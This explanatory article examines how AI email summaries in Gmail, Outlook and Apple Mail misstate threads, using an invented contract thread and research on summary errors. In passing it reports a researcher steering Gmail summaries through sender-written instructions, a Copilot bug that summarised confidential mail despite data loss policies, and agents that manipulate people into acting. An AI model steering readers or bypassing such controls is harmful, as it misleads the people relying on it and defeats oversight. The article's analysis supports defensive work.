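# Misleading AI summaries of email, and how to check them against the messages

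## How mail programs summarise messages

An AI email summary is a short text that a mail program generates from one or more messages using a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It appears near the messages or in place of their opening lines, and gives the main points, such as who wants what, what people have agreed and what has to happen by when. By late 2026, Gmail, Outlook and Apple Mail all offered such summaries. Someone in a hurry can act on a summary without opening the messages, so its accuracy matters.

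Mail programs differ in how much mail they cover in one summary. Apple Mail starts with individual messages. On a Mac, according to Apple's *Mac User Guide*, a short summary appears automatically under each unread email in the inbox, and a reader can also open an email and click Summarize at the top.

Gmail and Outlook mainly summarise threads, each of which is a message and its replies shown together as one conversation. In Gmail, Google's language model, Gemini, produces the thread summary, called AI Overview. Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries* describes it as a synthesis of the key points and replies. In Outlook, the reader selects "Summary by Copilot" above the thread, and Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, scans the conversation for key points, according to Microsoft's *Summarize an email thread with Copilot in Outlook*.

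Google also uses the name AI Overview for a feature that answers questions typed into Gmail's search bar. A user can ask, for instance, what milestones the team agreed for a project, and get a written answer instead of a list of emails. Google's *Search faster and smarter with AI Overviews in Gmail search* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid opening one thread after another. The answer can draw on the whole mailbox, whereas the thread summary covers only the conversation on the screen.

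AI Inbox, also part of Gmail, summarises the inbox without the user having to ask. Google's *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* describes a separate page with two lists. One suggests to-dos, such as a bill with its due date, and the other shows topics to catch up on, such as a trip whose details are spread across several threads. Google opened AI Inbox to Workspace accounts, which it sells to organisations, in October 2026. Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, noted that it still worked only for English-speaking users in the United States and that personal accounts needed a paid AI plan.

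Summarising a whole inbox is largely a matter of choosing which messages to mention. Brady Snyder tried Gmail's AI Inbox for a few weeks and described it in *I thought I'd hate Gmail's new AI Inbox, but it's surprisingly great* (Android Authority, 2026). It picked out a warning about unauthorised parking from an email with the subject line "A new post has been added to the wall", which Snyder might well have ignored. But Snyder and a partner sometimes received the same emails, and AI Inbox highlighted them for only one of the two.

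### What goes into a summary

Before a model can summarise a thread, the mail program has to work out which messages belong to it and their order. It does this mostly from the headers, the lines of technical information at the top of every email that people rarely see. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008) set out their standard layout. A 2024 draft revision of the same name, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standards for email, keeps the four fields that matter most here: Message-ID, In-Reply-To, References and Date.

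The Message-ID header holds an identifier that the sender's software creates for each message. A reply normally lists the identifier of the message it answers in its In-Reply-To header, and those of earlier messages in the chain in its References header. A program can follow these identifiers to rebuild the conversation. They are also a good way for a summary to cite messages, because a message's identifier stays the same even if its position in the thread changes.

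The Date header records when the sender finished and sent the message, by the clock on the sender's side. A program can use it to put messages in order and so tell an earlier figure from a later one. The header is unrelated to any dates written in the body. If a message sent on a Friday mentions a deadline on the 30th, the header holds Friday's date, and the 30th appears only in the body.

Most mail programs copy the earlier message underneath a reply, usually below a line giving the original sender and date. The copied text is either indented or marked with ">" at the start of each line. If a thread has five messages and each reply quotes everything before it, the first message appears five times, once as the original and four times as a quotation. The whole thread then contains fifteen message texts, of which only five are different.

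The developer can remove quoted messages before the text reaches the model or leave them in, but either choice can lead to a misleading summary. If the quotations stay in, an old price appears again inside a newer message, under a newer date and another person's name. Removing them avoids that and makes the input much shorter. But some people answer point by point between the quoted lines, and "Yes, fine" means nothing without the question above it. And if a colleague joins a conversation late, the quoted history may be the only copy of the early messages in that colleague's mailbox. Google does not explain on its help page for thread summaries how Gmail handles quoted text.

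Email summaries often leave out attachments. According to Google, AI Inbox does not support them, and it also skips encrypted emails and delegated inboxes (mailboxes that one person manages for another). It takes items only from Gmail's Primary tab and leaves out anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed. In Outlook on the web and the new Outlook for desktop, "Summarize a file" is a separate command for PDF, Word and PowerPoint attachments. Microsoft (2025) also announced a way to summarise emails and attachments through Copilot's chat window, but in April 2026 it paused the release on the web, Mac and desktop and continued it only on phones. So if a thread is about a contract attached as a PDF, the summary may well be based only on what people wrote about the contract.

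### How the model selects and rewrites

The companies do not publish every detail of their systems, but the general method is well known. The program joins the text of the messages, usually with the senders' names and the dates, adds an instruction to summarise, and sends it all to the model as one input. If the thread is too long for a single input, the program has to drop part of it, or summarise it in pieces and then summarise the summaries.

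The model then produces the summary one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment, given the whole input and the summary so far, and the program picks one of the likely ones. The model therefore selects and rewrites content at the same time, unless the developer has built the system to select important sentences first and then rephrase them.

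Many older summarisers were extractive, meaning that they copied selected sentences from the source. Language models are mostly abstractive, meaning that they compose new sentences. This is an advantage for email, because people write in fragments. If one person asks "Can you do Thursday?" and another answers "Yes, after three", a useful summary is "They will meet on Thursday after three", which appears in neither message. But a reader can't check that sentence by searching the thread for the same words, and the basic procedure doesn't compare it with the messages it came from.

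Developers can add such a comparison, and they can test the system before release. Blake Barnes, who runs the Gmail product at Google, told Fortune magazine that Google runs its features against large sets of test cases, or "evals", to keep the output grounded in fact (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI*). Such tests can measure how the feature performs over many inputs, but a reader can't use them to determine whether this morning's summary is correct. Google itself warns users that Gemini features "may suggest inaccurate or inappropriate information".

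### Where the summary appears

Gmail puts its summary at the top of the thread. Outlook does the same on a computer, but its phone apps put the summary below the email. In Apple Mail on the iPhone, the summary replaces the first lines of the email in the inbox list, according to iDownloadBlog's *6 Apple Intelligence features for the Mail app on iPhone and Mac*. Someone scrolling through that list sees the sender's name and subject line but none of the sender's own sentences, unless they open the message or turn summaries off in the settings.

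Some summaries come with a way back to the messages. In Outlook they "may also include numbered citations", in Microsoft's wording, and selecting a number opens the corresponding email. AI Inbox has a link beside each item, and where a task rests on several threads it lists them all. For Gmail's AI Overviews the position is less clear. Barnes told Fortune that they provide exact citations, and 9to5Google (2026) described citations to past threads in the answers that Gmail gives to search questions. Google's instructions for the thread summary mention no citations, only a button to minimise the summary and another to report a bad one. (The same card can offer a reminder for a task with a due date.)

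A summary may also not be kept. Microsoft told administrators that its cloud may hold the text of summaries generated through Copilot chat for a time, but does not keep it permanently unless the user saves it. If someone acts on such a summary and a dispute follows, the summary may no longer be available to check against the emails, which will still exist.

### Who gets summaries without asking

Until May 2025, people using the Gmail phone app had to tap "Summarize this email" to get a summary. Google's *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (2025) then introduced summary cards to simplify this. Free personal accounts in the United States got thread summaries in January 2026, and by the middle of the year Google was extending them to free accounts worldwide, in about eight languages. Android Authority's *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* reports that they appeared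 on only a few threads in a free account in India.

Google (2026) next announced, on 10 November 2026, that it was extending thread summaries and an email-drafting tool to all Workspace users aged 18 and over. Both features are on by default, but users and administrators can turn them off. Google allowed up to 15 days for the change to reach everyone.

Gmail's summaries are "on by default" only for accounts with "smart features" switched on. That setting starts on everywhere except the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan (Alamo, 2026, *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*). An employee in Chicago therefore gets the feature and a colleague in London doesn't, unless they or their employer has changed the setting. Even with the feature on, a thread may not open with a summary already in place. Google's notice refers to long threads, and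 its instructions for computers, as of August 2026, still told the reader to click "Summarize this email".

Gmail has no separate switch for summaries, so a user who doesn't want them has to turn off smart features, which also disables AI proofreading, suggested replies and the sorting of mail into tabs. An administrator can set a default for the whole company, but Alamo notes that each user can override it. The two larger Enterprise plans and a few education plans include a stricter setting that turns Gemini off in Gmail only.

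### An example thread

The thread below is invented. Priya is a supplier. Tom and Lena work for the company that may buy from her, and Lena is in its legal department. Clause 7 is in the contract the two companies would sign. The labels m1 to m5 stand in for Message-IDs. The table gives only the new text of each message, although in a real mailbox Tom's first reply would probably have Priya's quote copied underneath it.

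| Message | Date | From | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | Monday 1 June 2026 | Priya | Our price for the work is £48,000. The quote is open until Friday 12 June. |
| m2 | Monday 1 June 2026 | Tom | Agreed, provided legal clears clause 7. |
| m3 | Tuesday 2 June 2026 | Lena | Please do not sign until clause 7 is amended. |
| m4 | Wednesday 3 June 2026 | Priya | A correction to my quote: the price is £52,000, and the closing date is Wednesday 10 June. |
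| m5 | Thursday 4 June 2026 | Tom | I accept the price of £52,000. I am waiting for Lena. |

A **claim** is one statement in a summary that can be true or false on its own. "Priya corrected the price and the closing date" contains two claims, because she could have corrected one and not the other. A **source reference** identifies the message a claim is based on and, if possible, the exact words. For the claim about the price in this thread, the source reference is message m4 and the words "the price is £52,000".

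A **distortion** is a claim that misstates the content of the messages, such as "Priya lowered her price." An **omission** is something the reader needed from the messages that the summary leaves out. A summary that gave the new price but not the new closing date might contain no false claims and could still cause someone to miss the deadline. What counts as an omission depends on the reader. Lena needs to know the status of clause 7, while a bookkeeper setting money aside may need only the price.

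Now suppose that on Thursday evening, after Tom's last message, the mail program shows this line above the thread:

> "Tom and Lena approved Priya's £48,000 quote; sign by 12 June."

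## Why limiting an assistant's actions does not make its summary right

That line is wrong about nearly everything Tom needs to know. It gives the old price and the old closing date, and it counts Lena among the people who approved, though she asked her colleagues not to sign. A security team could still inspect the assistant that wrote it and find nothing wrong, because an assistant's permissions don't affect whether its text is true.

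**Containment** means limiting what an assistant can do, such as by giving it read-only access or requiring a person to approve every outgoing message. **Correctness** means that the assistant's text agrees with the messages and leaves out nothing the reader needs.

If the mail server refuses all requests from the assistant to send or delete messages, nothing the model generates can cause a message to be sent or deleted. An administrator can confirm this from the settings without reading any email, and it will hold for future emails too. But no setting can establish that a summary is correct, because that depends on whether it matches the particular messages it summarizes. A person or a program has to compare each summary with its emails.

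An assistant can have either property without the other:

| | The summary is correct | The summary is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The limits hold** | A read-only assistant shows Tom: "The price is now £52,000, open until 10 June. Tom accepts it, but Lena says not to sign until clause 7 is amended." | A read-only assistant shows Tom: "Tom and Lena approved Priya's £48,000 quote; sign by 12 June." |
| **The limits fail** | An assistant that must not read confidential mail gives an accurate summary of Lena's confidential notes on clause 7. | An assistant that may only draft replies sends one to Priya: "We accept £48,000 and will sign by 12 June." |

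Tighter permissions can limit what an assistant does, but they can't make a misleading summary accurate.

### Tom signs

Suppose Tom has the authority to sign contracts for his company, and the assistant can only read his mail and display text. On Thursday, he wrote in a thread that he was waiting for Lena. When he opens the thread on Friday morning, the summary at the top lists her among those who approved, so he assumes she replied overnight. The summary also gives the old price, which might make him hesitate, but the contract has the right figure, so he dismisses the old price as a slip and signs.

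The company now has a contract with clause 7 in the form Lena objected to. The assistant read five messages it had permission to read and displayed a line of text, which is all it is meant to do. Tom then signed the contract, as his employer allowed him to do. No permission check could have refused any of these steps, because each was allowed, including the harmful one, Tom's signing. The records would contain ordinary mail access and a valid signature.

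The wrong date can do damage through inaction. Suppose Tom does check with Lena, and she clears an amended clause on Tuesday 9 June. He believes the quote is open until Friday, so he waits until Thursday to sign, a day after it closed. Limiting the assistant's actions wouldn't prevent this, because the harm comes from Tom not signing in time.

### Two entries on OWASP's list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, classifies these failures as separate risks. In August, it published a new edition of its list of the ten most critical security risks in applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026). Excessive Agency is third and Misinformation is seventh.

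According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the new edition defines Excessive Agency as a weakness that allows damaging actions to follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. Its main causes are too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. In a mail program, that could mean a summariser that can also delete messages, one that can open the whole company's mailboxes when it needs only Tom's, or one that sends replies without asking. Tom's assistant has none of these faults.

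The same edition defines misinformation as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that appears credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an AI agent's action. The summary line above the thread fits this definition closely, because it is incorrect about the price and incomplete about clause 7, and Tom found it credible enough that he signed.

The recommended remedies also differ. For Excessive Agency, OWASP advises developers to give the model fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. For Misinformation, it advises them to ground the output in authoritative and current sources and to have the model verify claims before acting. In the example thread, message m1 is an authoritative source for the price because Priya wrote it, but it stopped being current when she sent m4.

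OWASP's diagram of the ten risks also puts Excessive Agency and Misinformation in separate layers. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article in French, describes three concentric layers, with the ways into a system on the outside. Excessive Agency is in the middle layer, among the weaknesses that pass an attack on and amplify it, and Misinformation is at the centre, as one of three final harms. The diagram follows an attack from the outside in, but a summary can be wrong without an attacker. The previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, gives the example of a medical chatbot that harms patients simply because its developer did not make it accurate enough. It also cites Air Canada, which lost a lawsuit after its chatbot gave travellers false information.

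Some evidence suggests that security specialists underrate this risk. OWASP based three-quarters of the 2026 ranking on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on 6,639 recorded incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, the widest gap for any of the ten risks. OWASP says "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" more often than the voters assumed. The incidents involve language-model applications in general, so they give no error rate for email summaries. They also come from public databases, which would probably never include a case like Tom's, since the company might not trace the mistake back to the summary.

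Most of the edition's general advice is about containment. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads, who tell developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead to build the system around it so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools it. In an OWASP press release (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, called for enforceable controls on what AI systems can "access, decide and do". This is sound advice for an assistant that sends email, but a read-only summariser may already follow all of it, and that would not have stopped Tom from signing.

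### Why an approval step doesn't close the gap

A natural response is to require a person to approve every important action. Suppose the company lets the assistant return contracts to suppliers only after Tom approves. A box appears on his screen with the message "Return the signed contract to Priya? Tom and Lena have approved the quote," and he clicks "Approve".

The approval step prevented anything from being sent until a person agreed. But the model that misread the thread also wrote the text in the box. Tom was supposed to check the model, but all his information came from it.

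OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends approval steps. Its example is an application that writes social media posts for a user, who has to approve each one before it appears. That can work well because the user can read what they are approving. But with the contract, the reason not to go ahead is a sentence in Lena's email of 2 June that the box doesn't show.

The developer could use ordinary program code to generate the box from the details of the action, which are the recipient's address, the name of the file and the price in it. The model could then no longer misdescribe the action. But Lena's objection isn't part of the action, so even an accurate description would leave it out. The box would have to display her message, or the request would have to go to Lena, who knows what she wrote. An approval step protects against a wrong summary only if the person approving has information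 that didn't come from the summary.

The same OWASP entry recommends that the system receiving a request, rather than the model, decide whether to allow it. A contract system built this way would still let Tom sign, because he is allowed to. The company could also add a box for clause 7 that only Lena can tick. This would have stopped the signature, because the system would no longer depend on anyone's account of Lena's view. This works well for approvals that a company can foresee, but people also settle many things by email that no one has built a form for.

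### What containment still achieves

Limiting an assistant's actions limits the damage an error can cause before a person acts on it. If the assistant had been able to sign contracts by itself, the misreading on Thursday evening could have committed the company within seconds. Because it had read-only access, the worst it could do was put a false sentence on a screen. The sentence stayed there overnight, and Tom could have checked it at any point by scrolling down to Lena's message or phoning her.

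An assistant with read-only access also cannot edit or delete the five messages, so anyone who doubts the summary can still check it against them.

This protection depends on a person reading the summary before any system acts on it. Suppose the company connects the summariser to its accounts system, which picks up prices from new summaries and sets the money aside. The summariser still has read-only access, but a mistake in its summary now changes the company's accounts without anyone reading it. OWASP's definition of Misinformation covers this arrangement too, because it mentions automated workflows and agents alongside human decisions. To judge whether mistakes are contained, a developer therefore has to check everything that receives the summary as well as the summariser's permissions.

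When a person acts last, responsibility can be hard to trace. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, one category in OWASP's separate list for AI agents covers agents that manipulate people into performing the final, recorded action themselves.

### Accurate summaries of forbidden mail

In early 2026, Microsoft's Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, even where organisations had data loss prevention policies, which restrict what software may do with sensitive material. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reported that Microsoft had confirmed this containment failure, first identified on 21 January.

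Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (2026) reports that the fault affected messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that inboxes were unaffected, although a sent reply may well have included the incoming messages below it. Microsoft told administrators that Copilot Chat had "incorrectly processed" the labelled emails. Copilot Chat should not have processed them at all, so even a flawless summary would have broken the policy.

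Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test run after the fix arrived, using a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot Chat replied that it could find an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content because of the label.

Restrictions of this kind can make a summary less complete even when they work as intended. Suppose Lena had labelled her message confidential and the policy had kept it from the assistant. A summary of the other four messages could get the price, the closing date and Tom's condition about clause 7 right, but leave out her request not to sign. The reply in the Project Bunny test suggests a remedy: telling the reader that a message exists and that the assistant may not use it. Tom would then at least know to open Lena's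 email himself.

### Summaries that a sender steers

A sender can also write a message that steers its own summary, as a researcher showed with Gmail in July 2025. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google said it continually trains its models not to follow malicious instructions and updates its collection of known examples. Google also said Gemini removes suspicious links from summaries and asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as deleting tasks.

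The training is meant to keep the summary itself correct. The other two measures limit the damage if the training fails. Removing a link prevents the user from clicking it, and a confirmation request lets them stop a deletion, but neither would correct a false price or deadline in the summary.

OWASP uses the term "prompt injection" for input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, and ranks it first on its 2026 list. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises developers to assume the model's defences will eventually fail, and to limit both what the model may do and what its output can reach. The second limit can only partly apply to a summary. The developer can keep the text away from payment systems and contract software, but it has to reach the reader, who may have the authority to sign.

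## How summaries misstate what was written

A summary can be wrong even when no one has tried to manipulate it. The summary above Tom's thread reads "Tom and Lena approved Priya's £48,000 quote; sign by 12 June". All four of its claims are wrong, although every name, price and date in it appears somewhere in the messages.

- "Tom approved the £48,000 quote." On Monday, Tom wrote "Agreed, provided legal clears clause 7." The summary keeps his agreement and drops the condition, which nobody had met by Thursday evening. By then he had also accepted a different price.
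- "Lena approved the quote." She had asked her colleagues not to sign. As a reporter warned in Tom's Guide's *I don’t use AI to write my emails*, AI can "flatten a disagreement between two people into a cleaner consensus".
- "Priya's price is £48,000." This was true until Wednesday, when she corrected it.
- "Sign by 12 June." The date is out of date too, and the verb is wrong. Priya wrote that her quote was open until a certain day, which limits how long she will hold the offer. The summary turns this into an instruction to sign, when the only instruction about signing in the thread is Lena's request not to.

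### Kinds of distortion

The table below compares quotes from the thread with invented summaries that distort them. The thread contains no tentative remark, so the row about tentative remarks uses an invented sixth message from Lena.

| Kind of distortion | In the messages | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | Lena: "Please do not sign until clause 7 is amended." | "Priya asked Tom not to sign until clause 7 is amended." |
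| Lost condition | Tom: "Agreed, provided legal clears clause 7." | "Tom agreed to the quote." |
| Outdated value | Priya, on Wednesday: "the closing date is Wednesday 10 June" | "The quote is open until 12 June." |
| Merged figures | Priya, on Monday: £48,000, open until 12 June. On Wednesday: £52,000, open until 10 June. | "Priya quoted £52,000, open until 12 June." |
| Invented cause | Priya: "A correction to my quote: the price is £52,000" | "Priya raised her price because of the changes to clause 7." |
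| Overgeneralisation | Lena: "Please do not sign until clause 7 is amended." | "Lena objects to the contract." |
| Tentative remark made definite | Lena: "I can probably look at clause 7 on Tuesday." | "Lena will look at clause 7 on Tuesday." |
| Material from outside the messages | No message describes clause 7. | "Lena wants changes to clause 7, which limits Priya's liability." |

A summary can easily attribute a statement to the wrong person, because people write emails in the first person and summaries are in the third. To summarize "I am waiting for Lena", the model has to work out from the header who "I" is. If the program has left quoted messages in, the nearest name above the sentence may belong to someone else. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors in summaries of conversations, links mistakes about speakers to this change of viewpoint. In its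 example, a person tells an AI assistant that a recipe sounds "very yummy", and the summary attributes the opinion to the assistant.

Mistakes about people were also common in older systems. In *Don't Believe Everything You Read*, Vakharia, Joshi and colleagues (2023) had six people label the errors, word by word, in summaries of 600 short chats. They recorded 492 errors, not counting missing information, and 212 of these were references to the wrong person. Wrong dates, places and other circumstances came next, with 131. In one of the paper's examples, "Mohit asked Darlene about the test" becomes "Darlene asked Mohit about the test", which uses the same words.

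Summaries easily lose conditions and hedges because a sentence is shorter without them and still reads well. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), a paper on evaluating summaries with checklists, covers both losses in one question, which asks whether the summary presents something as certain when the source has it as "uncertain, tentative, or conditional". Another question asks whether the summary attributes claims to the right people without "generalizing to broader consensus", which is what happened to Lena.

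People often hedge informally in email, with phrases like "should be fine" or "I think so", and summaries may drop these hedges first. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos with shortened versions, and found that summarising removed conversational hedges while formal ones became relatively more prominent. If the same is true of English email, a summary is more likely to drop the "probably" from Lena's "I can probably look at clause 7 on Tuesday" than the hedge from a formal sentence such as "Approval remains subject to review".

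A summary can also make a statement sound more certain by leaving out who made it. Suppose Priya writes "I have posted the signed copy" and the summary reads "The signed copy is in the post". Tom can no longer tell that this rests on Priya's word alone. Ramnath and colleagues found that 20.8% of the summaries they examined presented a speaker's statement as fact. They consider this acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem in, for example, a conversation between a client and a bank's customer agent.

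An outdated value is harder to spot than an invented one because the reader may remember seeing it. It may also appear more often than the current value. With all the quoted messages left in, Tom's thread would give the model "£48,000" five times and "£52,000" only three times. Outdated information also causes errors in news summaries. *Where did you get that?* (2025) compared statements in summaries of crisis news with the sentences they supposedly came from. It found six conflicts in meaning, too few to give a rate, and most arose because the information had changed over time.

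In the "merged figures" row, Priya quoted £52,000 and gave 12 June as a closing date, but not for the same offer. Ramnath and colleagues call this kind of error wrong linking. In their example, a summary turns a dish's "roasted beets and potato salad" into "roasted potato and beet salad". The error matters more in Priya's case because Tom would plan around an offer that nobody had made.

Priya called her new price a correction and gave no reason for it. A summary that adds a reason may sound more helpful than her email. Ramnath and colleagues give the example of a summary in which a person asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". In their data, information from outside the conversation appeared mostly at the end of the summary, where the model often added a closing comment, so the last sentence deserves a little more suspicion.

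A summary can misstate the messages even when the outside material it adds is true. Clause 7 may well limit Priya's liability, since supply contracts often include such a limit. But none of the five messages describes clause 7, and Tom would assume the description came from Lena.

Overgeneralisation widens a claim beyond what the writer meant. If a summary turns Lena's objection to one clause into an objection to the contract, Tom may think the deal is off. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted three changes: findings about some people became findings about people in general, past results moved into the present tense, and descriptions became recommendations. "Sign by 12 June" is an example of the third.

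DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by human experts. Asking for accuracy didn't help. On medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o overgeneralised 45% of the time when simply asked for a summary and 60% of the time when also told to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models did much better, at 20% or less. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and scientific abstracts are very different from email, so these percentages don't apply directly to email summaries today. But developers can't count on an instruction like "be accurate" to solve the problem.

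### A study of publicity emails

The most direct figures for Gmail, Outlook and Apple Mail come from a joint study by two marketing firms, described in BuzzStream's *AI-Generated Email Summaries* and Aira's *AI email summaries*. Aira pitches its clients' stories to journalists, and BuzzStream makes a tool for such pitching. The firms wanted to know what a journalist sees when a mail program summarises a pitch.

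In March and April 2026, the firms prepared between 4 and 11 versions of the email for each of 13 publicity campaigns. They changed one element at a time, such as the subject line, the bullet points or a table, to see how it affected the summary. They sent every version to two addresses at each of the three providers and analysed 628 summaries.

| | Google | Microsoft | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that misrepresented the email | 11% | 30% | 33% |
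| Average length of summary | 29 words | 157 words | 50 words |
| Content from the first half of the email | 87% | 65% | 82% |

Most of the mistakes concerned data, but one of the best examples is a piece of advice. An expert recommended keeping a car "as charged as possible - around 40-80% is ideal". Gmail's summary changed this to "charging to 40-80%". The expert was describing the level at which to keep the battery, but the summary appears to describe how far to charge it. Aira thought a reader could also take it as the amount of charge to add. A driver who unplugged at 40% every time would be following the summary but not the expert's advice to keep the car "as charged as possible".

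The expert's sentence is a little confusing, because a battery at 80% isn't as charged as possible. Another person judging the summary might have accepted it. The two firms also quote the sentence differently. BuzzStream quotes only "as charged as possible", so it looks as if the model added the range. Aira's fuller quotation shows that the range came from the expert.

Another email included a table that ranked cities separately for cost, commuting and schools. The summary overgeneralised by calling the city ranked first in one category "best for everything". A city can rank first for cost and near the bottom for schools, so the table had no overall winner unless one city led every category. Aira links the mistake to the way the model read the table's heading row. In another case, the model merged two similar statistics into one misleading statement.

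An email about an index of places listed Bexley, Crawley and Reading as the worst. Apple's summary added that this was due to "limited specialist clinics" and "below-average GP coverage", but according to BuzzStream, the email didn't give those reasons for the ranking.

About 5% of Copilot's summaries contained data that was not in the email. Aira's team suggested to BuzzStream that Copilot might be searching the web and picking up material from the link in the pitch, but said they had not yet tested this. Aira's own article leaves out this uncertainty and describes Copilot as pulling in "outside Bing context you never sent".

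### How far the figures can be trusted

BuzzStream's headline finding, that AI misrepresents data "roughly one in three times across all platforms", doesn't match its own results. Google's rate is 11%, or about one in nine, and the plain average of the three rates is about 25%. Aira's version, "up to 1 in 3", is accurate, although Aira also uses "roughly one in three" in places.

Gemini's summaries average only 29 words, which leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes, so Google's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini is more accurate. If each faulty summary contains just one mistake, Microsoft's Copilot does best, with about 1.9 mistakes per thousand words, compared with 3.8 for Google and 6.6 for Apple. This comparison is rough because the firms report only the share of summaries that are faulty, not the number of mistakes in each. For someone who reads one summary and acts on it,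 that share matters more than the number of mistakes per thousand words.

The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the 628 summaries came from only 13 campaigns. That is about 48 summaries per campaign, or 16 from each provider. The versions within a campaign shared most of their text, so a statistic that was easy to misread could cause the same mistake in many of those 16 summaries. If each provider supplied a third of the summaries, the difference between Apple and Microsoft is about six summaries, so it would be unwise to rank one above the other. Google's advantage is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

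A bigger problem is that the rates depend on what the raters counted as misrepresentation. The firms used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for part of the analysis, and say that people reviewed the results and checked whether summaries misrepresented the emails. But neither firm reports how often two reviewers agreed on the same summary. With examples as debatable as the car-charging advice, stricter or more lenient reviewers could have produced quite different rates.

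Both firms also have a commercial interest in presenting AI summaries as a serious new obstacle, since they sell help with writing and sending pitches. That interest gives them no obvious reason to favour Google over Apple. They published several examples with the original wording, so readers can judge at least those cases for themselves.

To see which part of an email a summary drew on, the firms searched the summary for keywords from each half of the email. BuzzStream concludes that "all platforms" take 82–87% of their content from the first half, but Microsoft's figure is 65%. Publicists normally put the news at the top, so a good human summariser would also draw mostly on the first half of a pitch. The figures therefore can't show whether the platforms favour text because it comes early or because it is important. Senders still have a reason not to leave a condition until the last paragraph,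 especially if the recipient uses Gmail or Apple Mail.

Copilot's summaries also varied a lot between recipients. It summarized the same email in 290 words for one and 87 for another. If Tom and Lena both used Outlook, one summary could mention clause 7 and the other omit it, so a correct summary in Lena's mailbox would not be evidence that Tom's was correct.

### Evidence on threads

A pitch is a single email from one sender, so the study couldn't show how often a model mixes up colleagues who reply to each other, or reports Monday's price after someone corrected it on Wednesday. The main test of summaries of whole threads is five years old.

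For *EMAILSUM*, Zhang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) collected 2,549 email threads, each with 3 to 10 emails, from the archives of a defunct technology company. People wrote two summaries of each thread, one under 30 words and one under 100. The researchers used these to train and test summarising models, mainly versions of T5, a language model that predates ChatGPT.

They then asked people to rate 100 of the short summaries and 100 of the long ones, with three raters for each. Short summaries averaged 4.04 out of 5 for faithfulness to the thread, and long ones averaged 4.29. For coverage of the important points, the averages were 3.89 and 4.22. The raters didn't agree closely. On a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was only about 0.09 to 0.23. It rose to between 0.36 and 0.63 when the researchers combined the five possible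 scores into three groups.

One of the two frequent errors Zhang and colleagues found was missing the sender's intent. In their example, Om emails the minutes of a meeting, which include the line "Nihar mentioned that we spent about 3 weeks in redefining the language". In the summary, Om tells Nihar that he spent three weeks redefining the language, although Nihar was the one who made the remark. The summary also picks out this one detail without mentioning that the email contains minutes.

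The other frequent error was confusing the sender with the recipient. Diana wrote to Nilesh that she had verified two fixes in a piece of software. In the summary, Nilesh told Diana about the fixes. If Nilesh's manager used the summary to find out who had checked the software, they would get the wrong name.

Raters gave both of these summaries an average of 3.3 out of 5 for faithfulness. A summary can therefore get a middling score even if it misstates who said what, and an average of 4 doesn't mean that most summaries were free of false claims. Such an average also can't be compared with the 11%, 30% and 33% in the publicity study, which are shares of summaries containing a misrepresentation.

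The closest recent measurement comes from Ramnath and colleagues, who examined summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They found at least one distortion in 70.3% of the summaries, not counting cases where the summary presented a speaker's statement as fact. About 24% had an error about speakers or turns, such as naming the wrong person or giving the wrong order.

This is far above Apple's 33%, but the researchers were stricter. They had two annotators check each summary for each of ten types of error, and they describe some of their own standards as harsh. A typical error affected one sentence. They also tested only one summariser, Llama 3.3 70B, which is well behind the strongest models of late 2026. In addition, conversations with an assistant usually have two speakers, whereas an email thread can have a dozen, some of whom join halfway through.

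No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often current systems misstate email threads, though several come close. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 206 tasks in an invented mailbox, and the best agent completed 33.5%. But the tasks could involve filing messages or arranging a meeting, so an agent could fail without stating anything false. *Lost in the Request* (2026) includes 100 questions whose answers depend on earlier messages in a thread, but it tests question answering, not summaries. *ThreadSumm* (2026) had human raters score summaries of threaded discussions on organisation and coverage, but a summary could do well on both while naming the wrong person.

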